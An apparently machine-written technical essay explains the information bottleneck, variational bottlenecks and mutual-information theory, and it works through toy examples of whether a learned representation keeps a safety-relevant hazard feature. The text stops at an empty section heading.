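# The information bottleneck and mutual-information objectives: which features a learned representation keeps, and whether safety-relevant ones are among them

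## Mutual information, representations and safety-relevant features

In most neural networks that classify images or answer questions, an early part, the encoder, turns the input into a list of numbers called the representation. The later parts use only the representation. An input usually contains far more detail than any one task needs, so the encoder can discard some of it without hurting performance on that task. For example, a program that counts cars doesn't need the grain of a photograph.

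The training objective determines which details a representation discards. Two families of objective define this choice using information theory. The information bottleneck rewards an encoder for keeping information that predicts a chosen target and discarding the rest. Contrastive learning rewards it for keeping what two versions of the same item, such as two crops of one photograph, have in common. Neither objective includes safety as a criterion. Yet acceptable behaviour often depends on a particular detail of the input, such as whether a question about chemistry comes from someone who plans to hurt people. A system that receives only the representation can respond to that detail only if the encoder preserves it.

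### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits; natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a two-headed coin has none. For a variable with just two values, one of which has probability f, the formula reduces to the binary entropy function, h(f) = f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)).

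Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Y makes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The two expressions are always equal, so knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y by as much as knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence, including kinds that a correlation coefficient misses.

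Suppose a machine copies a fair bit and gets one copy in ten wrong. Before anyone sees the copy, the uncertainty about the original is one bit. Someone who has seen the copy is 90% sure of the original, whichever value the copy shows, so the remaining uncertainty is h(0.1) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. The copy therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the original. MacKay (2003), a standard textbook on information theory, gives the same figure as the capacity of such a channel, which is the highest rate at which messages can pass through it with an arbitrarily low error rate. The figure is lower than the 0.9 people tend to expect because someone who sees only the copies can't tell which tenth are wrong, and a copy that is right half the time carries no information.

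Conditional mutual information is what Y tells about X to someone who already knows a third variable W:

I(X;Y|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|Y,W).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|W) can be smaller than I(X;Y), as when Y is informative about X but merely repeats W. It can also be larger. If X and W are independent fair coin tosses and Y records only whether they match, Y alone gives no information about X, so I(X;Y) is zero. But anyone who knows W can work out X from Y, so I(X;Y|W) is one bit.

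### What an encoder can do to information

An encoder maps an input X to a representation Z and may add noise, so the same input can give different codes. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, therefore define a representation as any stochastic function of the input, which a conditional distribution p(z|x) describes completely. The encoder has access only to X, so any other variable Y can affect Z only through X. Theorists write this as the chain Y → X → Z.

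The data processing inequality follows:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing cannot add information, because anyone who holds X could run the encoder themselves and so learns nothing about Y from Z that X did not already offer. The size of the loss also has an exact expression. The information that X and Z jointly carry about Y splits up in two ways, as I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) and as I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z). The term I(Z;Y|X) is zero, since Z has nothing to add for someone who knows X. What remains is

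I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z).

In words, the encoder has lost whatever the input could still tell about Y to someone who already had the representation.

If the encoder is invertible, so that X can be computed back from Z, the inequality holds in both directions and I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Rotating the code, rescaling it or encrypting it with a known key therefore leaves the mutual information unchanged. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, count this invariance as a desirable property. For many purposes it is, since the amount of information should not depend on the choice of units. However, it also means that mutual information does not reflect how hard the information is to extract.

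### Sufficient and minimal representations

Let Y be the target, the variable the system has to predict. A representation Z is sufficient for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), or equivalently if I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means that Z predicts the target as well as the full input X does. This is a weak requirement, since, as Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) point out in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, a copy of the input meets it without extracting anything.

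A minimal sufficient representation is a sufficient one for which I(X;Z) is as small as possible, which rules out a copy of the input. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun also describe the case of an encoder without noise, where the minimal representation sorts inputs into the fewest groups that still preserve all the information about the target. Two inputs that call for the same prediction go in the same group, however much they otherwise differ. A minimal representation can still consist of thousands of numbers, as long as together they carry little information about the input.

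What becomes of everything else? Achille and Soatto use the word nuisance for any variable N that affects the input but is independent of the target. They prove that a sufficient representation obeys

I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, the information that Z holds about the input beyond what the target needs. When the input fully determines the target, a minimal sufficient representation has no surplus, so it holds no information about any nuisance. Achille and Soatto present this as an advantage, with some reason. In object recognition, the object's position in the frame is a nuisance, and a classifier with no information about position cannot rely on accidental patterns in where objects appear in the training images.

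### A feature on which safety depends

Let S stand for a safety-relevant feature, meaning a property of the input that acceptable behaviour depends on. For a language model, the obvious example is whether a request would help someone do harm. Trained models represent something like this. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to harmfulness and differs from the direction for refusal. Shifting the activity along the harmfulness direction could lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful.

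The representation Z keeps all the information that the input X contains about S when I(Z;S) = I(X;S), that is, when Z is sufficient for S. I(Z;S) cannot exceed I(X;S), which may be less than H(S). For example, two people can type the same words with different intentions, and no encoder can distinguish those intentions from the text alone.

Suppose the input X consists of two independent fair bits: a topic bit A, which records whether a request concerns chemistry or cooking, and a hazard bit S, which records whether an answer would help someone do harm. Let the target be the topic, Y = A. An encoder that copies the whole input is sufficient for Y and retains two bits. An encoder that keeps only A is also sufficient, retains one bit, and is minimal. Its representation Z carries no information about the hazard, so I(Z;S) = 0. In Achille and Soatto's sense the hazard is a nuisance, like the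 position of an object in a photograph. The minimal sufficient representation discards it because the chosen target does not depend on it.

Treating the hazard bit S as fair, if anything, overstates its entropy. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. Then H(S) = h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits, and an encoder that discards S completely loses only that much information. Mutual information weights events by their probability, not by the harm a mistake would cause.

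### Containing, reading and acting

Saying that a model "has" information about S can mean that its representation contains S, that a later stage of the system can read S from the representation, or that the system acts on S. In practice, each can be true without the next, so a guarantee of one is not a guarantee of the next.

I(Z;S) measures how much information a representation Z contains about a safety-relevant feature S, and an ordinary language model's representation nearly always contains such information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied the decoder-only Transformer, the standard architecture for these models. They proved that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. Some weight settings make two prompts collide, but these occupy zero volume in the space of all settings,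 so random initialisation avoids them and gradient descent does not lead to them. Billions of comparisons on six models found no collisions. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had drawn a similar conclusion from the data processing inequality: under a mild assumption, contextual word embeddings hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Asking whether such a state contains information about harmfulness is therefore close to asking whether the prompt does. The question becomes more informative when the encoding is lossy, whether because of added noise, coarse rounding or a bottleneck, which discards information on purpose.

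*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that hidden states determine the input, but that computing the input from them is difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for reconstructing a prompt needs the internal states at every position in the text. The last state alone is enough in principle, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the distinction exact. Their example is a batch of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's sense the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them, but a reader without that computation learns nothing. So they fix a family 𝒱 of predictors that the reader is able to use. Let H𝒱(S|Z) be the lowest average error, measured as log loss, that any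 predictor in the family achieves when it guesses S from Z, and let H𝒱(S) be the lowest it achieves without Z. The usable information is the difference:

I𝒱(Z→S) = H𝒱(S) − H𝒱(S|Z).

If 𝒱 includes every possible predictor, 𝒱-information is ordinary mutual information. When 𝒱 is restricted, processing the data can increase 𝒱-information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that nothing is violated, because the processing creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. The second description seems better, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon's mutual information and still holds for it. The two papers agree on the substance. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a broader theory on the same point, that identical data can look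 random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power.

The two-bit input is enough to show the effect. We can replace the pair (A, S) with (A, B), where B is 1 if A and S differ and 0 if they match. This loses no information, since A and B together determine S. But neither A nor B alone carries any information about S, so logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, can do no better than assign 50% to every case. The table compares four representations, all sufficient for the topic, with figures in bits.

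| Representation Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;A) | I(Z;S) | Information about S usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and S | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, and a copy of S with 10% errors | 1.531 | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| A, and whether A and S differ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In real networks, researchers test whether S can be read from a representation by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict S from it. A linear probe estimates how much information about S a linear classifier can use. If it fails, a more powerful probe might still succeed. A flexible probe may succeed because it learned the task itself from its training examples, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) compared each probe's score with its score on a meaningless control task.

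If a system receives its input only through Z, the data processing inequality also applies to its output, which can carry no more information about S than Z does and can carry far less. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a language model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 candidate conclusions to check, half of them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its answers carried no information about validity. A linear probe on its internal states, tested on logical structures absent from the probe's training data, scored an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The model's output scores also carried information about validity. The margin between YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, but every margin fell on the YES side of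 the threshold. Shifting the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on medical triage, a safety-relevant task, using 400 patient cases, 144 of them hazardous. A linear probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.98, while the model's written answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. The gap is probably smaller than those numbers suggest. A refined method of parsing the answers raised the share flagged to 73%. The probe may also have relied partly on differences between the sources of the cases. A single physician wrote 132 of the hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages, and a classifier that only told these two sources apart would reach an AUC of about 0.83. Some gap remains, and it proved hard to close by intervening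 on the model's internals. The best steering method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged.

Evidence that a system uses S has to come from intervention. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with a 2021 method that removes the information from the representation in a controlled way, to distinguish what a probe can decode from what behaviour depends on. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, edited representations instead. Their agent searched a small grid for a key and a door. Before the agent began to reason, probes decoded without error whether it held the key and whether the door was open, even in states they had not been trained on. Yet edits to the agent's internal activity during reasoning gave only limited control over its next move. In three failures the researchers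 examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then chose to walk into it.

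## The information bottleneck and how it is solved

A minimal sufficient representation loses no accuracy in predicting the target, but an engineer might prefer to give up a little accuracy for a much smaller code. The information bottleneck expresses this trade-off as an objective with an adjustable weight between accuracy and code size. For small problems, one can compute exactly which features the best code contains at each weight.

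### A target in place of a distortion measure

Lossy compression already had a theory. In Shannon's rate-distortion theory, the designer first picks a distortion function d(x,z), which states how bad it is to represent the input x by the code z. The designer then looks for the encoder that stores the fewest bits while keeping the average distortion below some limit. With a weight β on distortion, the task is to minimise I(X;Z) + β E[d(X,Z)], where E denotes an average. The solution has the form

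p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β d(x,z)) / C(x,β),

where the constant C(x,β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each input goes mostly to codes that represent it with little distortion, and a larger β makes the assignment sharper.

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected to the first step, in which someone has to supply the distortion function d, because an arbitrary choice of d is an arbitrary selection of features. A designer who compresses speech using squared error between sound waves has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a loud hum matters more than a quiet consonant. Nobody knows the "correct" distortion function for speech, because nobody knows exactly which components of the sound a listener's brain uses.

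The information bottleneck method defines the relevant information in X as whatever helps to predict a second variable, the target Y. For speech, Y could be the transcript. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound, so an encoder can compress the recording heavily without losing any words. If Y is instead the speaker's identity, the encoder must keep the voice and can drop most of the words. The designer still decides what matters, by choosing Y, and for many problems a data set with a suitable Y already exists.

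The objective is to find the encoder p(z|x) that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the code stores about the input, and the second is the number of bits it supplies about the target, each of which offsets β stored bits. One can equally limit storage and maximise I(Z;Y), or fix the required I(Z;Y) and minimise storage. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that Witsenhausen and Wyner posed essentially this problem in 1975 to help answer a different question in information theory. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) allows other measures of usefulness in place of I(Z;Y).

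When β is 1 or less, a code that ignores the input is optimal. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) gives a one-line proof. By the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) is at most I(X;Z), so the objective is at least (1 − β) I(X;Z), which is never negative. A code that ignores the input scores exactly zero, so no code can score lower. As β grows very large, the optimum approaches the minimal sufficient representation, so the interesting values of β are above 1 but not very large.

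### Three equations and an algorithm

Tishby and colleagues showed that an optimal encoder must satisfy three equations together:

p(z|x) = p(z) exp(−β KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]) / C(x,β)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x|z)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL[p ‖ q] = Σ p log(p/q), with natural logarithms in the exponent. It measures how poorly the distribution q approximates p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The second equation gives the overall frequency of each code. The third gives the best prediction of the target from the code alone, with p(x|z) computed using Bayes' rule.

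The first equation has the same form as the rate-distortion solution, except that the KL divergence replaces the hand-picked distortion d. This divergence comes out of the minimisation, and it compares the prediction made from the input itself with the prediction made from the code. Its average over inputs and codes is I(X;Y|Z), the information about the target that the encoder has lost.

The first equation depends on an input x only through p(y|x), its distribution over targets. Inputs with the same p(y|x) therefore have the same code probabilities at every β, not only in a minimal sufficient representation. When the target is the topic bit A alone, the optimal encoder cannot distinguish a harmful chemistry question from a harmless one at any β.

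The three equations depend on one another, so they don't give the answer directly, but they can be turned into an iterative procedure. It starts from a random encoder, computes p(z) and p(y|z) from it, uses these to compute a new encoder, and repeats. Tishby and colleagues proved that every step lowers the same quantity or leaves it unchanged. That quantity cannot fall below zero, so the procedure converges.

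The procedure may not converge to the best code. The quantity it minimizes is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all of them jointly, so it can settle on an inferior solution. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, stresses that the equations are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum. For example, if Z ignores X, every value of Z gives the same prediction, so all the divergences for a given input are equal and the first equation returns the same empty code. This happens at every β, even where much better codes exist. A common precaution is to change β in small steps and start each run from the previous solution. Even then, Agmon notes, the number of iterations rises sharply near the values of β at which the optimal code changes its structure.

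*The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (2026) places the general problem in a class for which most computer scientists believe no fast exact algorithm exists, and it lists only a handful of cases with a known exact solution. The 1999 procedure is still useful. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which studies language models as lossy compressors, used a version of it to compute the best possible trade-off for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, though convergence began to fail above that size.

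Solving the problem at many values of β gives a curve, with stored information I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and predictive information I(Z;Y) on the vertical. No encoder can reach a point above it. The curve rises from the origin and levels off at I(X;Y), all the information the input has about the target. Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β. With β = 4, the encoder therefore stores information up to the point where one more bit would add only a quarter of a bit of predictive information.

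### Which bit enters first

Let the input again consist of two independent fair bits, the topic A and the hazard S. This time the label has two parts, a topic tag and a hazard tag. Annotators get the topic wrong one time in ten and the hazard wrong three times in ten, with independent errors. The topic tag carries 0.531 bits about A, as computed earlier, and the hazard tag carries 1 − h(0.3) = 0.119 bits about S. In total, the input carries 0.650 bits about the label.

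An encoder that merges harmless with harmful requests therefore loses 0.119 bits of information about the label, while one that merges chemistry with cooking loses 0.531 bits. The bottleneck derives its distortion measure from this label, so confusing the two topics counts as more than four times as bad as confusing harmless with harmful.

The two halves of the problem are independent, so we can solve them separately and combine the answers. Each half is a fair bit that the label copies with error rate ε, which is one of the few cases with an exact solution. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) and Agmon both derive this solution from an inequality called Mrs. Gerber's lemma. The best code is a noisy copy of the bit. If the code has error rate δ, it stores 1 − h(δ) bits and supplies 1 − h(ε(1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε)) bits about the label.

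Consider a very faint copy, barely better than a coin toss. Its correlation with the bit is a small number t, and for such weak dependence mutual information is close to t²/(2 ln 2) bits. The label's own noise multiplies the correlation by 1 − 2ε, so the code's information about the label is close to (1 − 2ε)² t²/(2 ln 2). Dividing the second figure by the first, each stored bit brings (1 − 2ε)² bits of prediction. This is the best rate available, because returns diminish as the copy gets cleaner. Storing a bit costs 1 in the objective and each predictive bit earns β, so storing anything at all pays only when β(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1. The bit enters the code when

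β > 1/(1 − 2ε)².

The threshold is 1/0.64 = 1.56 for the topic, with 10% errors, and 1/0.16 = 6.25 for the hazard, with 30% errors. Agmon's exact solution also gives the quality of each copy at any β. The table lists some values, with information in bits.

| β | Errors in the copy of A | I(Z;A) | Errors in the copy of S | I(Z;S) | I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no copy | 0 | no copy | 0 | 0 |
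| 2 | 5.4% | 0.70 | no copy | 0 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 0.99 | no copy | 0 | 0.53 |
| 8 | almost none | 1.00 | 11.6% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 16 | almost none | 1.00 | 0.5% | 0.96 | 0.65 |

Between the thresholds, I(Z;S) is exactly zero, so the optimal code contains no information about S. Raising β from 2 to 6 only makes the copy of A more accurate, until it has about three errors in 100,000. The label does depend on S, so S isn't a nuisance in the technical sense, and a sufficient representation would have to include it. The optimal code still omits S because each bit stored about S adds at most 0.16 bits of information about the label, compared with 0.64 for A.

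The loss is also easy to overlook, because a code that keeps A and drops S still supplies 0.531 of the 0.650 available bits, or 82%. The best possible accuracy in predicting the topic tag from this code stays at 90%, while accuracy on the hazard tag falls from 70% to 50%, which is chance.

Even above the threshold, the representation picks up S gradually as β rises. At β = 8, a perfect copy of S would still be worse than leaving S out, because it would store one bit and add only 8 × 0.119 = 0.95 to the relevance term. A copy with 11.6% errors is better than leaving S out, because it stores 0.48 bits and adds 0.55.

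The threshold at which S enters depends strongly on the quality of the hazard labels. If annotators mislabelled hazards only 10% of the time, S would enter together with A at 1.56. The threshold rises to 25 at 40% errors and 100 at 45%, and at 50% S never enters. The example also assumes that the two bits are independent. If harmful requests were more common among chemistry questions, even a code that kept only A would carry some information about S.

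*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version of this threshold. For any X and Y, the best code remains empty until β passes some value β₀, and 1/β₀ is the highest ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z) that any encoder can achieve. The paper also shows that this highest ratio equals the largest possible ratio of a shift in the label's distribution to the shift in the input's distribution that causes it, with both shifts measured by KL divergence.

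The same formula applies to rare hazards. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and annotators still mislabel 30% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones. Learning that a request is harmful shifts the input's distribution by log₂ 1000, about 10 bits, but raises the probability of a hazard tag only from 0.30 to 0.70, a divergence of 0.49 bits. The ratio of the second shift to the first is about 0.049, and no other shift gives an appreciably higher ratio, so the representation starts to keep the hazard at a β of about 20 instead of 6.25. A rare hazard therefore needs cleaner labels or a larger β than a common one to be kept.

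Wu and colleagues looked for such thresholds in networks trained on handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST, a standard set of digit images, with 20% of the labels flipped. The networks learned nothing and classified at chance until β reached 3.25, after which accuracy rose sharply. This threshold is somewhat higher than the 1/0.36 = 2.78 given by the formula for a fair bit. The approximations used in training may partly explain the difference, and so may network size, since encoders with 128 hidden units per layer needed a higher β to start learning than encoders with 512. With very noisy labels, the transition could come at a β of about 500.

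With more than two classes, there can be a series of thresholds. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, showed that at each transition the code gains whichever missing component of the input correlates most strongly with the target. In their test on four MNIST digits, each with a different rate of label noise, the networks learned the digits in order from least to most noise. They learned the noisiest digit earlier than the theory predicted, which Wu and Fischer attributed to the gap between the true objective and its trainable approximation. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with 20% label noise, their method predicted nine transitions and matched many of the visible jumps.

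### The variational information bottleneck

The 1999 algorithm needs a table of p(y|x) for every possible input, which is infeasible for photographs or text. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) replaced both mutual informations with bounds that a neural network can compute and train on. They put β on the compression term, so a large β means strong compression. We keep β for the target term and call their weight λ, where λ = 1/β.

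For each input x, the encoder network outputs a list of means μ(x) and a list of standard deviations σ(x). The code z is a random draw from the Gaussian distribution with those means and standard deviations. Without the noise from this draw, a continuous code could store an unlimited amount of information in its decimal places.

Next comes the target term. By definition, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and H(Y) is a property of the data that training cannot change. Computing H(Y|Z) exactly would require p(y|z), which means averaging over all inputs that could have produced z. A second network, the decoder, therefore supplies an approximation q(y|z). Its cross-entropy, the average of −log q(y|z) over the data, is the ordinary loss for training classifiers. The cross-entropy exceeds H(Y|Z) by the average KL divergence between p(y|z) and q(y|z), which cannot be negative. Hence

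I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy,

and lowering the usual classification loss raises a floor under the target information.

The compression term needs a bound in the other direction. I(X;Z) is the average over inputs of KL[p(z|x) ‖ p(z)], where p(z) is the overall distribution of codes. That distribution is again intractable, since it mixes one Gaussian for every possible input. Alemi and colleagues substituted a fixed distribution r(z), the standard normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The substitution adds KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)], which again cannot be negative, so

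I(X;Z) ≤ average of KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

Putting the two bounds together, dividing by β and dropping the constant H(Y) gives the training loss:

L = average of ( −log q(y|z) + λ KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] ).

Apart from terms that training cannot change, this loss is an upper bound on the bottleneck objective, so reducing the loss lowers that bound.

Training adjusts the encoder using gradients, which measure how the loss would change if μ(x) or σ(x) changed slightly, but these can't be calculated directly through a random draw of z. The standard fix is reparameterisation, which draws noise η from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ(x) + σ(x)η. All the randomness is then in η, which doesn't depend on the network, and z is an ordinary function of μ and σ. A single draw per input gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

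For Gaussians the penalty has a simple formula. One coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

If the encoder gives a coordinate mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for some input, the penalty is ½(4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 2.32 nats, or 3.34 bits. Moving the mean away from zero contributes 2 nats, and narrowing the spread contributes the other 0.32. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has no penalty, but if it has those values for every input, it carries no information about the input. At β = 6.25 the weight λ is 0.16, so the 2.32 nats add 0.37 to the loss. The encoding therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the cross-entropy on that input by more than 0.37 nats.

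The penalty can exceed the information the code stores. Suppose the encoder assigned a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 to every input. The coordinate would carry no information, but the penalty would still be 2.32 nats per input, all of it from the gap KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)]. Training tends to close this gap, because it can shift all the codes back towards zero without making prediction worse, but a measured penalty is still only an upper bound on I(X;Z).

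I(Z;S) cannot exceed I(X;Z), so by this bound, a small average penalty proves that the code Z contains little information about a safety-relevant feature S. For example, an average penalty of 0.1 nats limits that information to about 0.14 bits. A large penalty doesn't show whether the code contains information about S, because the information could be about anything in the input.

Alemi and colleagues tried the method on MNIST with a code of 256 coordinates. With λ = 0.001, or β = 1,000, the network misclassified 1.13% of test images. The same architecture without a bottleneck misclassified 1.38%, a difference of 25 images in 10,000, and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, it misclassified 1.34%. They present the improvement as evidence that the bottleneck is a decent regulariser, not as a record. The results were best when the penalty allowed roughly 10 to 100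 bits per image. Naming one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so the most accurate codes may have been far from minimal, with room for much besides the digit. When λ rose above about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply.

Researchers have since used the same loss to train reward models, with human preferences as the target. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training compresses representations without such a penalty.

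### When the input determines the target

The thresholds for A and S depended on noise in the labels. Many classification problems have no such noise. In digit classification, for example, each image shows one digit, so the label is a function of the input, Y = f(X). Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) showed in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* that the objective behaves quite differently in this case. They put β on the compression term, as Alemi and colleagues did, but the values below follow the convention used for A and S unless the text gives a λ.

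A code can copy the label with probability α and otherwise output a blank. Its only information about the input is information about the label, so I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) both equal α H(Y) bits. No code can do better, because I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z) under the data processing inequality. As α goes from 0 to 1, these codes trace a straight line from the origin to the corner where both quantities equal H(Y). Beyond that corner the curve is flat, because I(Z;Y) cannot exceed H(Y).

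Sweeping β, the usual way to explore the curve, fails when the curve is a straight line. Each β selects the point where the slope is 1/β, but here the slope is 1 all the way up. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes the result as a single kink at β = 1. The empty code is optimal below the kink, and the full copy of the label is optimal above it, with an objective value of (1 − β)H(Y). At exactly β = 1 every point on the line ties, so the sweep never singles out a code of intermediate size.

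In the example, suppose perfect annotators tag both topic and hazard, so that Y = (A, S). Both thresholds fall to 1, and the code keeps both bits at any larger β. If the annotators tag only the topic, the code omits S at every β. So with a deterministic target, whether the code keeps S depends on whether the label distinguishes harmful from harmless inputs, and adjusting β above 1 has no effect.

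The second problem is that codes at the same point on the line can keep different information. With Y = (A, S), at least three codes store one bit and predict one bit: one keeps only A, one keeps only S, and one copies both bits half the time and outputs a blank otherwise. All three are optimal for a budget of one bit, so the objective does not favour the code that keeps S, the hazard bit.

Kolchinsky and colleagues make the same point with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. An optimal code might merge border collies with golden retrievers before it merges border collies with teapots, as one would hope, but a code that randomly blanks out a fraction of the labels does equally well. A variant of the bottleneck that penalizes the entropy of the code, H(Z), instead of I(X;Z) rules out the random blanks, because their randomness adds to the penalty. But if the classes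 are equally common, this variant still scores grouping dogs with teapots as highly as grouping dogs with dogs.

Kolchinsky and colleagues address the first problem by squaring the compression term and maximising I(Z;Y) − λ I(X;Z)². On the straight line both informations equal some amount r, so the quantity to maximise is r − λr². It peaks at r = 1/(2λ), or at the corner if the corner is at a smaller r. Different values of λ now select different points, and squaring the term also works when the curve bends. For Y = (A, S), setting λ = 0.5 selects a one-bit code but doesn't determine which of the three it will be. Kolchinsky and colleagues say that identifying useful representations requires some criterion beyond the bottleneck.

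They tested this on MNIST with a noisy code of two coordinates, which makes the codes easy to plot. When they varied λ in the ordinary objective, they found only three kinds of solution. With λ = 0 the code was uncompressed, at about 8 nats. For small positive λ it formed ten tight clusters, one per digit, at the corner of the curve, where both mutual informations equal ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. For larger λ it carried no information. The change from ten clusters to no information came at λ = 0.45 rather than the predicted 1, a difference they attribute to practical details of the training.

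With the squared term, the number of clusters fell gradually as λ increased, from ten at λ = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The groupings were arbitrary and differed between runs with the same λ. One run with three clusters gave the digits 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits in the third. If one of those digits had stood for a hazard, whether it kept its own cluster would have depended on the run.

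These problems also arise when labels are only nearly clean. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that when the target is within a small distance ε of being a function of the input, every optimum of the ordinary objective lies within order −ε log ε of a single corner point. According to the formulas for a fair bit, with 1% label errors the code starts to carry information about the bit at β = 1.04, and by β = 2 it already copies the bit with only about one error in 8,000.

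The deterministic case also covers most real training sets, because each input occurs only once, with one label. Within the training data, the label is therefore a function of the input, even when the annotator was guessing. This technically includes the MNIST images whose labels Wu and colleagues flipped at random. They still found a threshold well above 1, presumably because their networks could not easily memorise which images had false labels, so the flips acted as noise.

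## Whether ordinary training discards irrelevant information

Most models are trained only to reduce prediction error, with no penalty on the information in their representations. If this training still discards information that does not help predict the target, ordinary models could lose the hazard bit, as the optimal codes did. Researchers have disagreed since 2015 about whether it does, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure information in a network.

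### The claim of two phases

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed treating each layer of a network as a representation Z and plotting it as a point on the same axes as the bottleneck curve. They argued that a network has to compress in order to generalise to inputs absent from its training data. Their argument uses a worst-case bound on the error in estimating I(Z;Y) from n training examples. The bound grows in proportion to K/√n, where K is the effective number of distinct codes, roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z). Storing one more bit doubles K, so keeping the bound the same requires four times as many examples. This gives a reason to want compression but doesn't show that training produces it, and Tishby and Zaslavsky saw no reason to believe that existing training algorithms would reach the optimal point.

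Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that training does compress the network's representation of its input. They trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers narrowing from 12 units to 2, on an artificial task. Each input was one of 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary digits, giving 12 bits of entropy. Only about 0.99 bits of that was information about the label, so a good representation could discard most of the rest. Each unit applied the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into.

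Training went through two phases. In the first, the layers gained information about the label. In the second, which took up most of the training, their information about the input, I(X;Z), fell. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the change to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random sample of examples at each step. Early on, the average gradient is much larger than its random fluctuations, and the error drops quickly. Once the error is small, the fluctuations dominate, and the weights change almost at random while the error stays low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that these random changes erase details of the input that are irrelevant to the label. The final layers were on or very close to the optimal bottleneck curve, and they believed that this compression largely explains why deep networks overfit so little.

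### What a binned measurement tracks

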